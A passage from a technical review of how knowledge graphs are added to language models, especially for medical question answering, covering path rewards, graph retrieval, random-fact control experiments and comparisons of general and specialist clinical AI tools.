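Either reward alone gives most of the gain, and adding the path reward to the answer reward gives another 2.7 points. Part of the improvement may also come from updating more parameters. Fine-tuning used LoRA, which left the original parameters fixed, while the reward stage changed the whole model. When Kansal and Jha limited the reward stage to the LoRA parameters, accuracy was only 66.8%.

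Questions with more hops may not require more reasoning steps. The 14-billion-parameter model did best on five-hop questions, at 89.3%, which is surprising if each hop adds a necessary step. In one published example, the path runs from a bone cancer through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide to pregnancy and an anabolic steroid. The question is what to consider before giving the cancer patient something to build muscle. A model can skip most of the path if it knows that some anabolic steroids can cause birth defects. The model's answer correctly gave that fact and did not mention brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide.

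*Lung-R1* (2026), which concerns the diagnosis of lung disease, sets a stricter standard. Besides rewarding a correct diagnosis, it extracts the medical claims from the model's reasoning and compares each with a graph:

$$R_{\text{graph}} = \frac{N_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{\max(N_{\text{claim}}, 1)}$$

If two of four claims have full support and one has partial support, the reward is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. The false claim that cocaine is not an illicit drug should earn nothing. Synonyms count as partial support, so a mismatch in names lowers the reward less. A model could still earn the full reward for this part by making one safe claim, so the system also rewards reasoning whose relations and paths are consistent with the graph.

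*MedCEG* (2025) takes its rewards from graphs built for 10,000 individual clinical cases. Such a graph can record what happened to the patient as well as general medical facts.

### Looking facts up when a question arrives

Graph retrieval keeps the facts outside the model until someone asks a question. A program then links words in the question to nodes in the graph, selects triples or paths, and writes them into the prompt as ordinary text. For the invented note, the prompt would contain the note and the statement that cocaine is an illicit drug. Retrieval can work with an unchanged model. K-BERT also adds facts to the input, but it needs a modified transformer and fine-tuning.

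In *Leaps Beyond the Seen* (2025), a system matches keywords from a patient's record to UMLS concepts, and a separate network trained by reinforcement learning extends paths from those concepts. The paths guide a language model as it writes discharge instructions. Retrieval can supply a fact that the language model never learned, but matching a keyword to the wrong concept brings the wrong facts into the prompt. Even when the facts are right, the model still has to apply them to the patient.

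The table compares the usual form of each method. Updating a fact is easiest when the system reads the graph each time it runs.

| Method | Where the facts enter | Do the language model's weights change? | Can engineers update a fact later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples in the sentence (K-BERT) | Input, during fine-tuning and use | Yes, in fine-tuning | Yes, by editing the graph |
| Entity vectors (ERNIE) | Word vectors in the upper layers | Yes, in pretraining and fine-tuning | Partly, by computing new entity vectors, though the model may need more training |
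| New pretraining targets (UmlsBERT, KeBioLM) | Training targets and added vectors | Yes, in pretraining and fine-tuning | Mostly by retraining |
| Graph network beside the model | A second network, whose output joins the language model's | Usually, though engineers can train only the added parts | Yes, by editing the graph, if the network can handle the new entities |
| Generated training text (ClinicalGPT, MedReason, QwQ-Med-3) | Training examples | Yes, in fine-tuning | Only by more training |
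| Path rewards (Kansal and Jha, *Lung-R1*) | Scores for the model's reasoning | Yes, in reinforcement learning | Only by more training |
| Graph retrieval | Prompt, when a question arrives | Not necessarily | Yes, by editing the graph |

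## Do models use the content of the graph they are given?

Adding a knowledge graph to a BERT-era model often raised its score, but in most tests the model did just as well with random facts as with the right ones. The clearest exceptions came from tasks that depend on how two things are related. Newer models do use facts placed in their prompts. It is unknown whether they use graph facts learned through fine-tuning, because no one seems to have published a test comparing random facts with the right ones for these models.

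### Replacing the facts

Suppose a model labels 80% of hospital notes correctly without a graph and 84% with one. The gain could come from the facts in the graph or from something else, such as extra parameters. To find out, researchers replace the facts that match each note with random facts from the graph and keep the rest of the method the same. For the note "Cocaine socially", the random fact might be that aspirin treats headaches. Researchers can also replace the facts with noise, meaning random numbers.

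It matters when the researchers replace the facts. If they train and test a new model with random facts, they learn whether a model needs the right facts to reach 84%. If they train with the right facts, freeze the model and replace the facts only for the test, they learn whether that particular model depends on them. The two results can differ:

| New model, trained and tested with random facts | Original model, tested with random facts | Likely explanation |
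|---|---|---|
| 84% | 84% | The right facts neither caused the gain nor affect the answers |
| 84% | 76% | The model relies on the facts, but a model can reach the same score without them |
| 80% | 76% | The right facts caused the gain, and the model relies on them |
| 80% | 84% | The right facts helped during training, but the model no longer needs them |

The original model can score below 80% with random facts because it learned to rely on the added facts, so wrong ones mislead it.

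### Five methods trained on random facts

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained and tested models with random facts. It used K-BERT, which writes triples into the sentence, and four methods that add entity vectors: ERNIE, KeBioLM, LUKE and KnowBert. It covered 12 datasets and ran each experiment five times. The table gives average F1, except for KnowBert, where it gives accuracy.

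| Method and task | Comparison model, no injection | Right facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, financial names | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| KeBioLM, chemicals (BC5) | 92.9 | 93.24 | 93.06 | – |
| KeBioLM, diseases (BC5) | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | – |
| KeBioLM, diseases (NCBI) | 89.1 | 88.46 | 88.91 | – |
| KeBioLM, genes (BC2GM) | 83.8 | 83.99 | 83.25 | – |
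| KeBioLM, molecular biology (JNLPBA) | 79.4 | 78.81 | 78.81 | – |
| ERNIE, types of entity (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, relations (TACRED) | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | – |
| ERNIE, relations (FewRel) | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | – |
| LUKE, reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KnowBert, word meanings (WiC) | – | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |

The K-BERT rows use its medical graph for medical terms and HowNet, a Chinese vocabulary graph, for financial names. On medical terms, the gain over BERT splits into a part that needs the right facts and a part that doesn't:

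$$\underbrace{94.00 - 92.5}_{\text{whole gain: } 1.50} = \underbrace{94.00 - 93.89}_{\text{right facts: } 0.11} + \underbrace{93.89 - 92.5}_{\text{everything else: } 1.39}$$

Replacing the graph's facts with random ones preserves 93% of the gain, and replacing them with noise preserves 86%. Scores vary enough between runs that the right facts could still raise the score by up to about half a point, but they can't explain most of the improvement.

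KeBioLM averages 86.49 with the right facts and 86.52 with random ones. On two of its five tasks, it scores below BioBERT with either set, so those tasks show no gain that the facts could explain. ERNIE also shows no gain on TACRED, where Fu and colleagues could not reproduce the published score of 68.0 and suspect errors in the dataset.

On FewRel, by contrast, the correct facts account for 2.25 points of ERNIE's 2.98-point gain. Fu and colleagues warn that ERNIE's TransE vectors may reveal the answer, because the difference between two entities' vectors approximates the relation the model must name. ERNIE's developers had removed the tested facts, which should limit this problem. Even if some answers leaked, the result shows that a model can use relational information from a graph when it helps with the task.

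### Why might noise help?

Fu and colleagues suggest that the added facts work like data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of examples so that a model can't fit each one too closely. For ERNIE on Open Entity, the gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on held-out examples shrank whether they added the right facts, random facts or noise, which suggests less overfitting in all three cases. They present data augmentation as a hypothesis and allow for other explanations.

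Alternatively, noise may not help at all. The scores without injection come from earlier papers, not from new runs with the same code and settings. Some also come from a different starting model. For example, LUKE builds on RoBERTa, but the table compares it with BERT, so part of its lead probably comes from RoBERTa's better pretraining. To find out whether noise helps, Fu and colleagues would have needed to run each model again with nothing added. The comparison between right and random facts doesn't have this weakness, because both sets of runs used the same method.

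### Fewer and simpler facts

Fu and colleagues suspected that the graphs contained too much information for a model to sort out during fine-tuning. They tested this with a plain version of BERT, marking each entity in the text and adding its triples at the end. As they added more triples per entity, the advantage of correct facts over random ones generally shrank.

To fix this, they used a smaller graph that gives only each entity's name, type and general concept. For a sentence about a famous internet cat, the added text is "Grumpy Cat cat animal". The general concepts come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database with 117,000 concepts, whereas Wikidata has more than 80 million entities.

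| Task | BERT, nothing added | Right concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 | 83.43 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 | 61.04 |
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 | 75.09 |

On FewRel, the right concepts raised the score and random ones lowered it, so the model was using their content. This is strong evidence for one task, but FewRel was also the exception for ERNIE, which scored slightly higher there with its full graph (87.87). The TACRED difference is less certain because the random-concept score had a standard deviation of 8.84 across runs. The Open Entity difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

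A model could also achieve the FewRel result without learning many facts about the world. If one entity is a person and the other is a city, "born in" is a plausible relation and "capital of" is not. Knowing the type of each entity may provide most of the benefit.

Fu and colleagues also tried adding concepts to ChatGPT's prompt, using 50 examples from TACRED. ChatGPT got 46 right with concepts and 44 with either ordinary triples or nothing added. A difference of two answers is too small to show a benefit, and they did not test random concepts.

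Choosing facts more carefully may help on some tasks, but it did not improve scores on a test of rating how similar two sentences are. In *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Bhana and van Zyl (2022) adapted K-BERT to English and ran each experiment ten times. BERT scored 85.73 on this test, compared with 85.66 when facts from Wikidata were added and 85.65 when the facts were hand-picked. None of these differences was statistically significant.

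When a model sorted news articles into four subjects, adding facts chosen by a program raised its accuracy only from 94.60% to 94.65%. Hand-picked facts raised it to 95.24%, a statistically significant gain of about 49 correct answers out of 7,600. But people also picked facts for the test articles, and they tried to pick ones that would help with the task. Adding "football club" after "Manchester United" nearly reveals that the article is about sport. Part of the gain may therefore come from the people who picked the facts, and Bhana and van Zyl did not compare the hand-picked facts with random ones.

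### Altering the graph of a trained model

Models that learned with the right facts may depend on them even if other models can do without. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested this with two systems, RN and MHGRN. Each combines BERT with a network that processes part of ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). The researchers trained both systems on the original graph, froze them and then altered every link in the graph in one of five ways:

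- They swapped the relation names of pairs of links.
- They gave each link the least plausible relation name, according to a scoring program.
- They connected each link to an unrelated entity, so that the child might be located in a volcano.
- They deleted all but ten links.
- They used reinforcement learning to train a program, called a policy, that chose implausible relation names while keeping accuracy as high as possible.

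The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and elementary science. The last row is from a separate test in which the researchers replaced the graph network's output with zeros.

| Graph used in the test | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate model) | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
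| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relation names swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible names | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Links moved | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Nearly all links deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Names chosen by policy | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Output set to zero | 53.1% | 54.0% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

On OpenBookQA, the systems barely used the graph's facts. Deleting nearly every link left RN's accuracy unchanged and lowered MHGRN's by 0.4 points. With the graph network's output set to zero, RN still kept 58% of its advantage over the model trained without a graph, and MHGRN kept 73%. So either training with a graph improved the rest of the system in a way that persisted without the graph, or the training runs differed for another reason.

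On CommonsenseQA, however, all four simple alterations removed the whole gain, so the systems did depend on the graph's relations and links. Raman and colleagues conclude that altering a graph extensively can have little effect on performance, but on this dataset that applies only to the learned policy, whose altered graphs kept a little over half of the gain. Training rewarded the policy for preserving correct answers, so it could search for the wrong relation names that reduced performance least. Its result shows that a graph can look like nonsense to people and still help a model, but not that any nonsensical graph would help.

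One likely reason for the contrast is that CommonsenseQA's questions were built from ConceptNet. The graph often contains the link a question is about, so removing or changing the graph should matter more there than on OpenBookQA.

Fu and colleagues ran a similar check on ERNIE. They gave a trained model the right entities and then random ones, and its answers on TACRED were the same for more than 99.6% of examples. The added vectors therefore had almost no effect on this model's answers after training.

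### Do graph paths explain the answers?

Some graph-based systems highlight the path that most affected an answer, and their designers present it as an explanation. Raman and colleagues took 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and asked three people to rate the top path for each answer choice. The raters scored each path from 0 to 1 for readability (whether it made sense) and usability (whether it was relevant to the question).

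| Graph and dataset | Readability | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Original, CommonsenseQA | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| Altered by policy, CommonsenseQA | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| Original, OpenBookQA | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Altered by policy, OpenBookQA | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The raters agreed only slightly, so small differences mean little. But they rated nearly all the paths as irrelevant, including those from the original graph. A doctor shown such a path beside a correct diagnosis would have little reason to believe the path explains the diagnosis.

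### Counting links

A system can depend on the graph and still use it in a very simple way. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined three graph networks that work alongside a language model on CommonsenseQA. They trained each network with a method that removes unnecessary parameters. The method removed almost all of the parameters that process each node's starting vector, which identifies the node as, for example, "knife" or "bread", without reducing accuracy. The parameters that process relation types were much harder to remove.

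They then built a network that does little more than count. Each link from node $i$ to node $j$ starts with a number $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on its relation type and on whether its nodes come from the question, the answer or elsewhere. Each node starts with a count $n_i$ of zero. In each of two rounds, the network adds the count of the node at the start of a link to the link's number, and then adds up the links that arrive at each node:

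$$e_{ij} \leftarrow e_{ij} + n_i, \qquad n_j = \sum_i e_{ij}$$

Suppose the question is what people use to cut bread. If "knife" has links to "cut" and "bread" weighted 0.9 and 0.4, it gets a count of 1.3 in the first round, while "pillow" gets zero if it has no links to the question. The system adds each answer's final count to the language model's score and picks the answer with the highest total.

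| System | Graph network's parameters | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | – | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| With MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| With QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| With the counter | 3,000 | 74.5% | 70.3% |

An even simpler version, which counted each combination of relation and node types and passed the totals to a small network, scored 74.1% on CommonsenseQA. The larger networks may be capable of more complex reasoning, but they had no advantage on these tests.

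The counter does use the graph. It raises RoBERTa's accuracy by more than five points, and it depends on which concepts are linked and on the types of those links. But it has no information about what the nodes mean, so a false link counts as much as a true one of the same type. It uses something close to co-occurrence, with relation types added. This fits the CommonsenseQA results from Raman and colleagues, where changing either the links or their relation names removed the gain.

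For a question about which drug to give, a counter could learn that `may_treat` links favour an answer and `contraindicated_with_disease` links count against it. It would do less well when a drug treats the patient's infection but could damage their kidneys, because the right choice depends on how serious each effect is for that patient.

### How many facts does a model absorb?

Fu and colleagues changed the facts only during fine-tuning and testing. All their models except K-BERT had already been pretrained with the correct facts, which could have left useful knowledge in the parameters. A model later given random facts might still benefit from that knowledge.

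Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, examined this earlier stage in ERNIE and K-Adapter. K-Adapter adds new layers to RoBERTa and trains them to identify relations in sentences matched with Wikidata triples. The researchers trained a small network to predict the enhanced model's vector for an entity from the original model's vectors for that entity and its neighbours in the graph:

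$$h_i \approx f\left(\sum_j a_{ij}\, W x_j\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the original vector for entity $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight the network gives it when predicting the new vector for entity $i$. The formula leaves out some intermediate steps. If Kirkcaldy gets a high weight in predicting the new vector for Adam Smith, the enhanced model has probably brought the two closer together. Hou and colleagues counted a triple as integrated if its weight was above 0.1.

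By this measure, ERNIE and K-Adapter integrated only about 20% to 30% of the triples, and K-Adapter integrated fewer than 0.01% of those for dates of birth and death. Showing K-Adapter more sentences about a fact didn't help, since the correlation between the number of sentences and the weight was −0.0055.

The threshold makes the exact share unreliable. The weight for Adam Smith's birthplace was 0.108, so a slightly higher threshold would have excluded it. The weights for each entity add up to 1, so no more than nine can exceed 0.1, however much the model learned. This may partly explain why well-connected entities such as China appeared to gain so little. The method also does not use the names of relations, so it can show that a model links Adam Smith with Kirkcaldy, but not that the model learned he was born there.

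Hou and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they repeated the knowledge training using only the material that matched integrated facts. For K-Adapter, this was about 10% of the sentences, but its F1 on Open Entity barely changed, from 75.94 to 75.95. ERNIE kept 62% of its entity vectors, and its F1 rose from 73.19 to 74.62 on Open Entity but fell from 71.13 to 70.60 on FIGER, another test of sorting entities into types. When they instead removed the integrated facts and kept the rest, the models did much worse on FIGER. So some of the graph's content mattered in pretraining, although most of it could be left out.

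### Would other tasks give a different result?

In seven of the 12 datasets that Fu and colleagues used, the task is to find names in text. A model can often recognise a chemical from its spelling and the words around it, without any information about what the chemical treats. A graph of drugs and diseases would then add little, and random facts would do no harm once the model had learned to ignore them.

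This objection is fair for KeBioLM's tests but less convincing for K-BERT's medical test, where the graph is almost a dictionary for the task. If K-BERT had used the graph as a dictionary, the right facts should have helped more than random ones. Knowing an entity's type should also help on Open Entity, but ERNIE did no better there with the right entities.

Relation tasks are a better test because relational facts should matter most there. Their results are less discouraging, although the gains are small. The right facts helped on FewRel with both ERNIE and the smaller concept graph, and KeBioLM did slightly better on relation tests when its entity vectors started from UMLS relations instead of random values.

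### The same control on newer models

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned only models that are tiny by current standards. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six much stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained a question and about 50 triples from Wikidata, and the control replaced the triples with those for another question. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

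When the prompt also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, the average score fell from 0.627 with the right triples to 0.231 with the wrong ones. When the prompt limited them to the triples, the score fell from 0.579 to 0.005, but this comparison is less useful because a model that follows the instruction can't answer from memory. With the wrong triples and the first prompt, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others, so they depended almost entirely on the graph's content for facts they didn't know.

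Canedo also kept the triples needed to reach the answer and replaced only the ones around them. The score barely changed, from 0.579 to 0.583, so the models could pick out the relevant facts. These results are much closer than those for BERT-era models to what engineers hope a graph will do. The task makes this easier because the questions are directly about facts in the graph, and the model receives those facts as readable text instead of vectors from a separate program.

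Not every model uses a graph in its prompt so well. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that proposed solutions to 100 battery design problems with a real, random or shuffled graph, and measured the share of the graph's entities that appeared in each answer. This share was 29 percentage points higher with the real graph than with a random one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 3.8 points higher for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.8 points higher for Mistral 7B. Mentioning an entity doesn't show that a model understood its relations, but Gemini also matched the graph's relation types better when the relations were in their proper places, while Mistral matched them slightly worse in that case.

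Control experiments on other kinds of graph give mixed results. *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) describes a fine-tuned language model that classifies research papers using the papers they are linked to by citation. It scored 74.83% with the correct links, 74.35% with no graph and 73.11% with neighbours taken from other examples. The links therefore affected its answers, but the correct ones raised its score by less than half a point compared with no graph. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) found that disrupting the links made no significant difference on most of its datasets, while in *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) randomly shuffling the links clearly lowered accuracy. These graphs show which texts or items are connected, so the results don't establish whether models learn facts such as which drug treats which disease.

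That would require running the same control on a current model fine-tuned on a knowledge graph, which no published study seems to have done. MedReason makes the closest medical comparison, between reasoning based on graph paths and reasoning written without a graph, but it doesn't test what happens when the graph's facts are wrong or irrelevant.

Random triples may also be too harsh a control for this kind of training. Text generated from scrambled triples would teach the model false medical facts, so a lower score could reflect the harm they do as well as the loss of true ones. A fairer test would compare two sets of true facts of the same size and format, one relevant to the test questions and one from an unrelated part of medicine. If both raised the score equally, the improvement would probably come from learning the question format or the style of reasoning more than from the particular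 facts.

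## When does looking facts up in a graph help a model answer?

Current models use the facts in their prompts, as Canedo found, but an added fact helps only if the model didn't already know it. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) gave four OpenAI models access to a medical graph. The models' scores on medical exam questions barely changed, while their scores on questions about invented drugs and diseases rose from about 22% to nearly 100%. Plain text with the missing facts worked just as well, so the gain did not depend on the graph format. Retrieval can also introduce a new kind of error, in which a model cites a real document as evidence about the wrong drug.

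### From a question to a triple

Suppose a doctor asks which drugs treat diphtheria. A system like the one that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru built answers in four steps:

1. A program links the entities. It converts the question and the names of the graph's nodes into vectors and finds the closest match, here the node for diphtheria.
2. A language model writes a query in Cypher, a language for searching graph databases. A simplified version is `MATCH (d:Drug)-[:INDICATION]->(:Disease {name: "diphtheria"}) RETURN d.name`, which requests every drug with an "indication" link to that node.
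3. The database runs the query and returns the matching names. If the query fails or finds nothing, the language model can rewrite it up to two times.
4. A program adds the results to the prompt, and the model answers the question.

Writing a query that returns anything from the graph is harder than it may seem. When the language model made up its own names for entities, none of its queries returned anything. With vector search and a few worked examples, 82% of the queries for exam questions returned a result, though not necessarily the fact needed to answer the question. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries for all four models, so the weaker models didn't need to be able to write them.

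Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tried a simpler method without queries. It finds the nodes closest to the question and adds the triples around them to the prompt.

### Known facts and invented facts

The exam questions came from MedQA, and the graph was PrimeKG. For the invented facts, the researchers generated a second graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms, with 150 four-choice questions answerable from it.

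| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, nearby triples | MedQA, queries | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

On MedQA, the largest change was a loss of 3.4 points, and across two full runs no change was larger than 5.5 points. The margins of error are 4 to 7 points, so the graph could still have a small effect in either direction. The larger test did not reproduce the pattern from an earlier eight-question pilot, in which weak models appeared to gain 25 points (two questions) and strong ones to lose 12.5 (one question).

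A third test combined 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease with 80 invented ones in a single graph. All four models answered every textbook question correctly with or without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored between 22.5% and 32.5% without the graph and 100% with it.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when the deciding fact lies outside the model's training. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports a related result for retrieved text. Adding retrieved passages lowered the score on HealthBench, which measures the quality of medical answers, by 0.01 for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without the passages, so they mainly interfered with its answers.

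### Problems with the design

A MedQA question usually describes a patient, and the model has to weigh several findings. The invented questions were new to the models, but answering them took only a lookup. In the mixed test, a short program with no language model looked up every answer correctly. The near-perfect scores show that the retrieval system works and that models can use its results, but they don't show that a graph would help with a difficult case involving an unfamiliar drug.

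The mixed test avoids this problem because both sets of questions are lookups. However, the models already scored 100% on the textbook facts, so they had no room to improve there. A better test would include facts that models get right only some of the time, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that they did not try this.

GPT-4.1-nano got 29% of the MedQA questions wrong, so it had room to improve. If it already knew the facts in PrimeKG, as the researchers argue, it must have failed to apply them, much like the models that Jullien and colleagues tested. But the MedQA result could also be due to PrimeKG lacking facts that the questions require, such as which test a doctor should order first. The study doesn't report how often the graph contained the fact needed to answer a question.

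Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also develop the graph database they tested. The MedQA result goes against their commercial interest, which makes it more credible. Their advice to use graphs for private hospital data favours their product, and they have not yet tested it on such data.

### Does the fact have to come from a graph?

In another experiment, the model answered 80 questions about 40 invented facts that appeared only in written descriptions. It scored 20% without the descriptions and 100% with the right description in the prompt. It also scored 100% when a language model first extracted the facts from the text and stored them in the graph, so either format could supply the missing fact.

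The graph did halve the number of language model calls. The text method made 80, one for each question. The graph method made 40 to extract the facts, then answered the other 40 questions by lookup. It also recorded where each fact came from. But the experiment doesn't show whether facts are easier to find in a graph or in text, because Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put the right description straight into the prompt.

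### Guessing what a drug does from its name

Without a graph, the models answered questions about real new drugs much more accurately than questions about invented ones. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru chose 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. They asked which drug treats a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong answers. The models were right about 84% of the time without a graph.

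The researchers attribute this to drug names, which follow an international system. For example, the ending "-penem" belongs to a group of antibiotics, so a drug with that ending is the obvious choice for a urinary infection. One drug whose name didn't indicate its use was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer. The models got it right in only 1 of 12 attempts without the graph, but answered correctly with it.

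Drug names probably don't explain every correct answer. The models answered correctly about 83% of the time on tividenofusp alfa, a treatment for Hunter syndrome (a rare inherited disease), although its name reveals little. Companies often publish trial results years before a drug reaches the market, so the models may have learned about some of these drugs in training.

*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models guess a drug's properties from its name. It used invented drugs such as "dimicillin", which joins a made-up beginning to a real ending. The ten models often treated such drugs as real and gave them the properties of the class that the ending indicates. They were generally more cautious about names with no real part, such as "dimiglimto".

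To measure how much a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name, Mo and colleagues compared the probability it gave to the right definition for three versions of the name:

$$\text{Affix score} = \frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{neither}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{real}}$ is the probability for the real name, $p_{\text{ending}}$ for a name that keeps only the real ending, and $p_{\text{neither}}$ for a name with both parts made up. If these are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 0.75, so the ending alone has three-quarters of the effect of the full name. The researchers averaged the score over ten made-up variants of each drug.

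Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the name's ending for 206 of 653 real drugs and on the full name for 157. For another 250, its answers did not reliably differ from those for a made-up name. OLMo-3-7B, another small model, tended to rely more on endings for drugs that were rarer in its training data, although the correlation was weak (−0.21).

The ending of a drug's name is a legitimate clue to its class, since the naming system is meant to indicate class. It becomes a shortcut when the answer depends on the particular drug. For example, OLMo described the antihistamine antazoline using facts about the decongestant naphazoline. A graph should therefore help more with facts that distinguish a drug from others in its class than with facts they share.

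### General models and specialist medical tools

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru were following up a comparison that Vishwanath and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialist tools for doctors. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, a news report on the study, gives these scores:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' own questions (1 to 4) |
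|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

This doesn't show that retrieval makes models worse. The companies behind the specialist tools don't disclose which language models they use, and those may be weaker than the three general ones. UpToDate also refused to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

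The study is disputed. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that peer reviewers objected to the first two tests because general models may have seen the answers in training. The researchers then added 100 questions based on what doctors had asked in their work, and 12 doctors graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence has called for a retraction and alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest, while the researchers stand by their results and disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models, but the company helped collect the data and paid the doctors who graded the answers.

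When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru repeated parts of the comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on MedQA. It scored 90.9 on Consensus, an easier version of HealthBench, but only 46.5 on the full version. The benchmark's own ideal answers scored about 47 on the full version. The published HealthBench score of 88.0 therefore seems to come from the easier version.

According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that hospitals develop models with their own data. That data would contain facts public models have not seen, but neither study tested whether a graph is a good way to supply those facts.

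### Gains in diagnosis and health prediction

Some medical studies report gains from a graph. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, built DR.KNOWS, which finds medical concepts in a hospital note and traces up to two links from each one in UMLS. It adds the highest-ranked paths to the prompt for a language model, which then lists the patient's diagnoses. With five worked examples in the prompt, the paths raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 21.0 to 26.0. For a fine-tuned T5 with 770 million parameters, F1 rose only from 26.2 to 27.8.

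Two medical professionals also judged GPT-3.5's answers for 92 notes. They agreed with its reasoning in 55% of cases when it had the paths and 50% when it didn't. It left out diagnoses more often with the paths (16% versus 10%), though this difference could be due to chance.

Many of the paths were irrelevant. Even in the best set-up, fewer than a quarter of the concepts that DR.KNOWS retrieved matched a recorded diagnosis. One note included "no known drug allergies", but DR.KNOWS matched the words "drug allergy" and retrieved a path to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine. The negation mattered here, as it did in "Denies illicit drugs". Another path for the same note led to the correct diagnosis, cirrhosis of the liver, but GPT-3.5 left it out. Gao and colleagues did not compare the retrieved paths with random ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the content of the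 retrieved paths.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Healthcare Predictions with Knowledge Graph Community Retrieval*, reported larger gains with a system called KARE. KARE uses a patient's coded hospital record to predict whether the patient will die during the next visit or return to hospital within 15 days. Its graph combines UMLS with relations extracted from PubMed abstracts and relations generated by a language model. A language model summarises groups of related triples, and KARE adds the most relevant summaries to the patient's record. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on these expanded records and on explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

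| What Mistral 7B received | Accuracy on return to hospital, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|
| Patient record | 56.1% |
| Record and PubMed abstracts | 58.8% |
| Record, with training on written explanations | 64.7% |
| The same, with graph summaries | 72.2% |
| The same, with graph summaries and similar patients | 73.9% |

KARE beat text retrieval by about 15 points, but the text version had no training on written explanations. For a model that did have this training, the graph summaries added a substantial 7.5 points, though Jiang and colleagues did not test whether text would have added as much to the same model. Without fine-tuning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.4% from the record alone and 52.3% with KARE's additions, both below the 53.5% it would have scored by predicting that nobody would return.

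Removing the relations generated by a language model from the graph lowered accuracy the most, while removing UMLS lowered it the least. Jiang and colleagues suspect that UMLS contributed little because the system had replaced specific conditions with broad categories, such as "cardiovascular diseases" for a heart attack.

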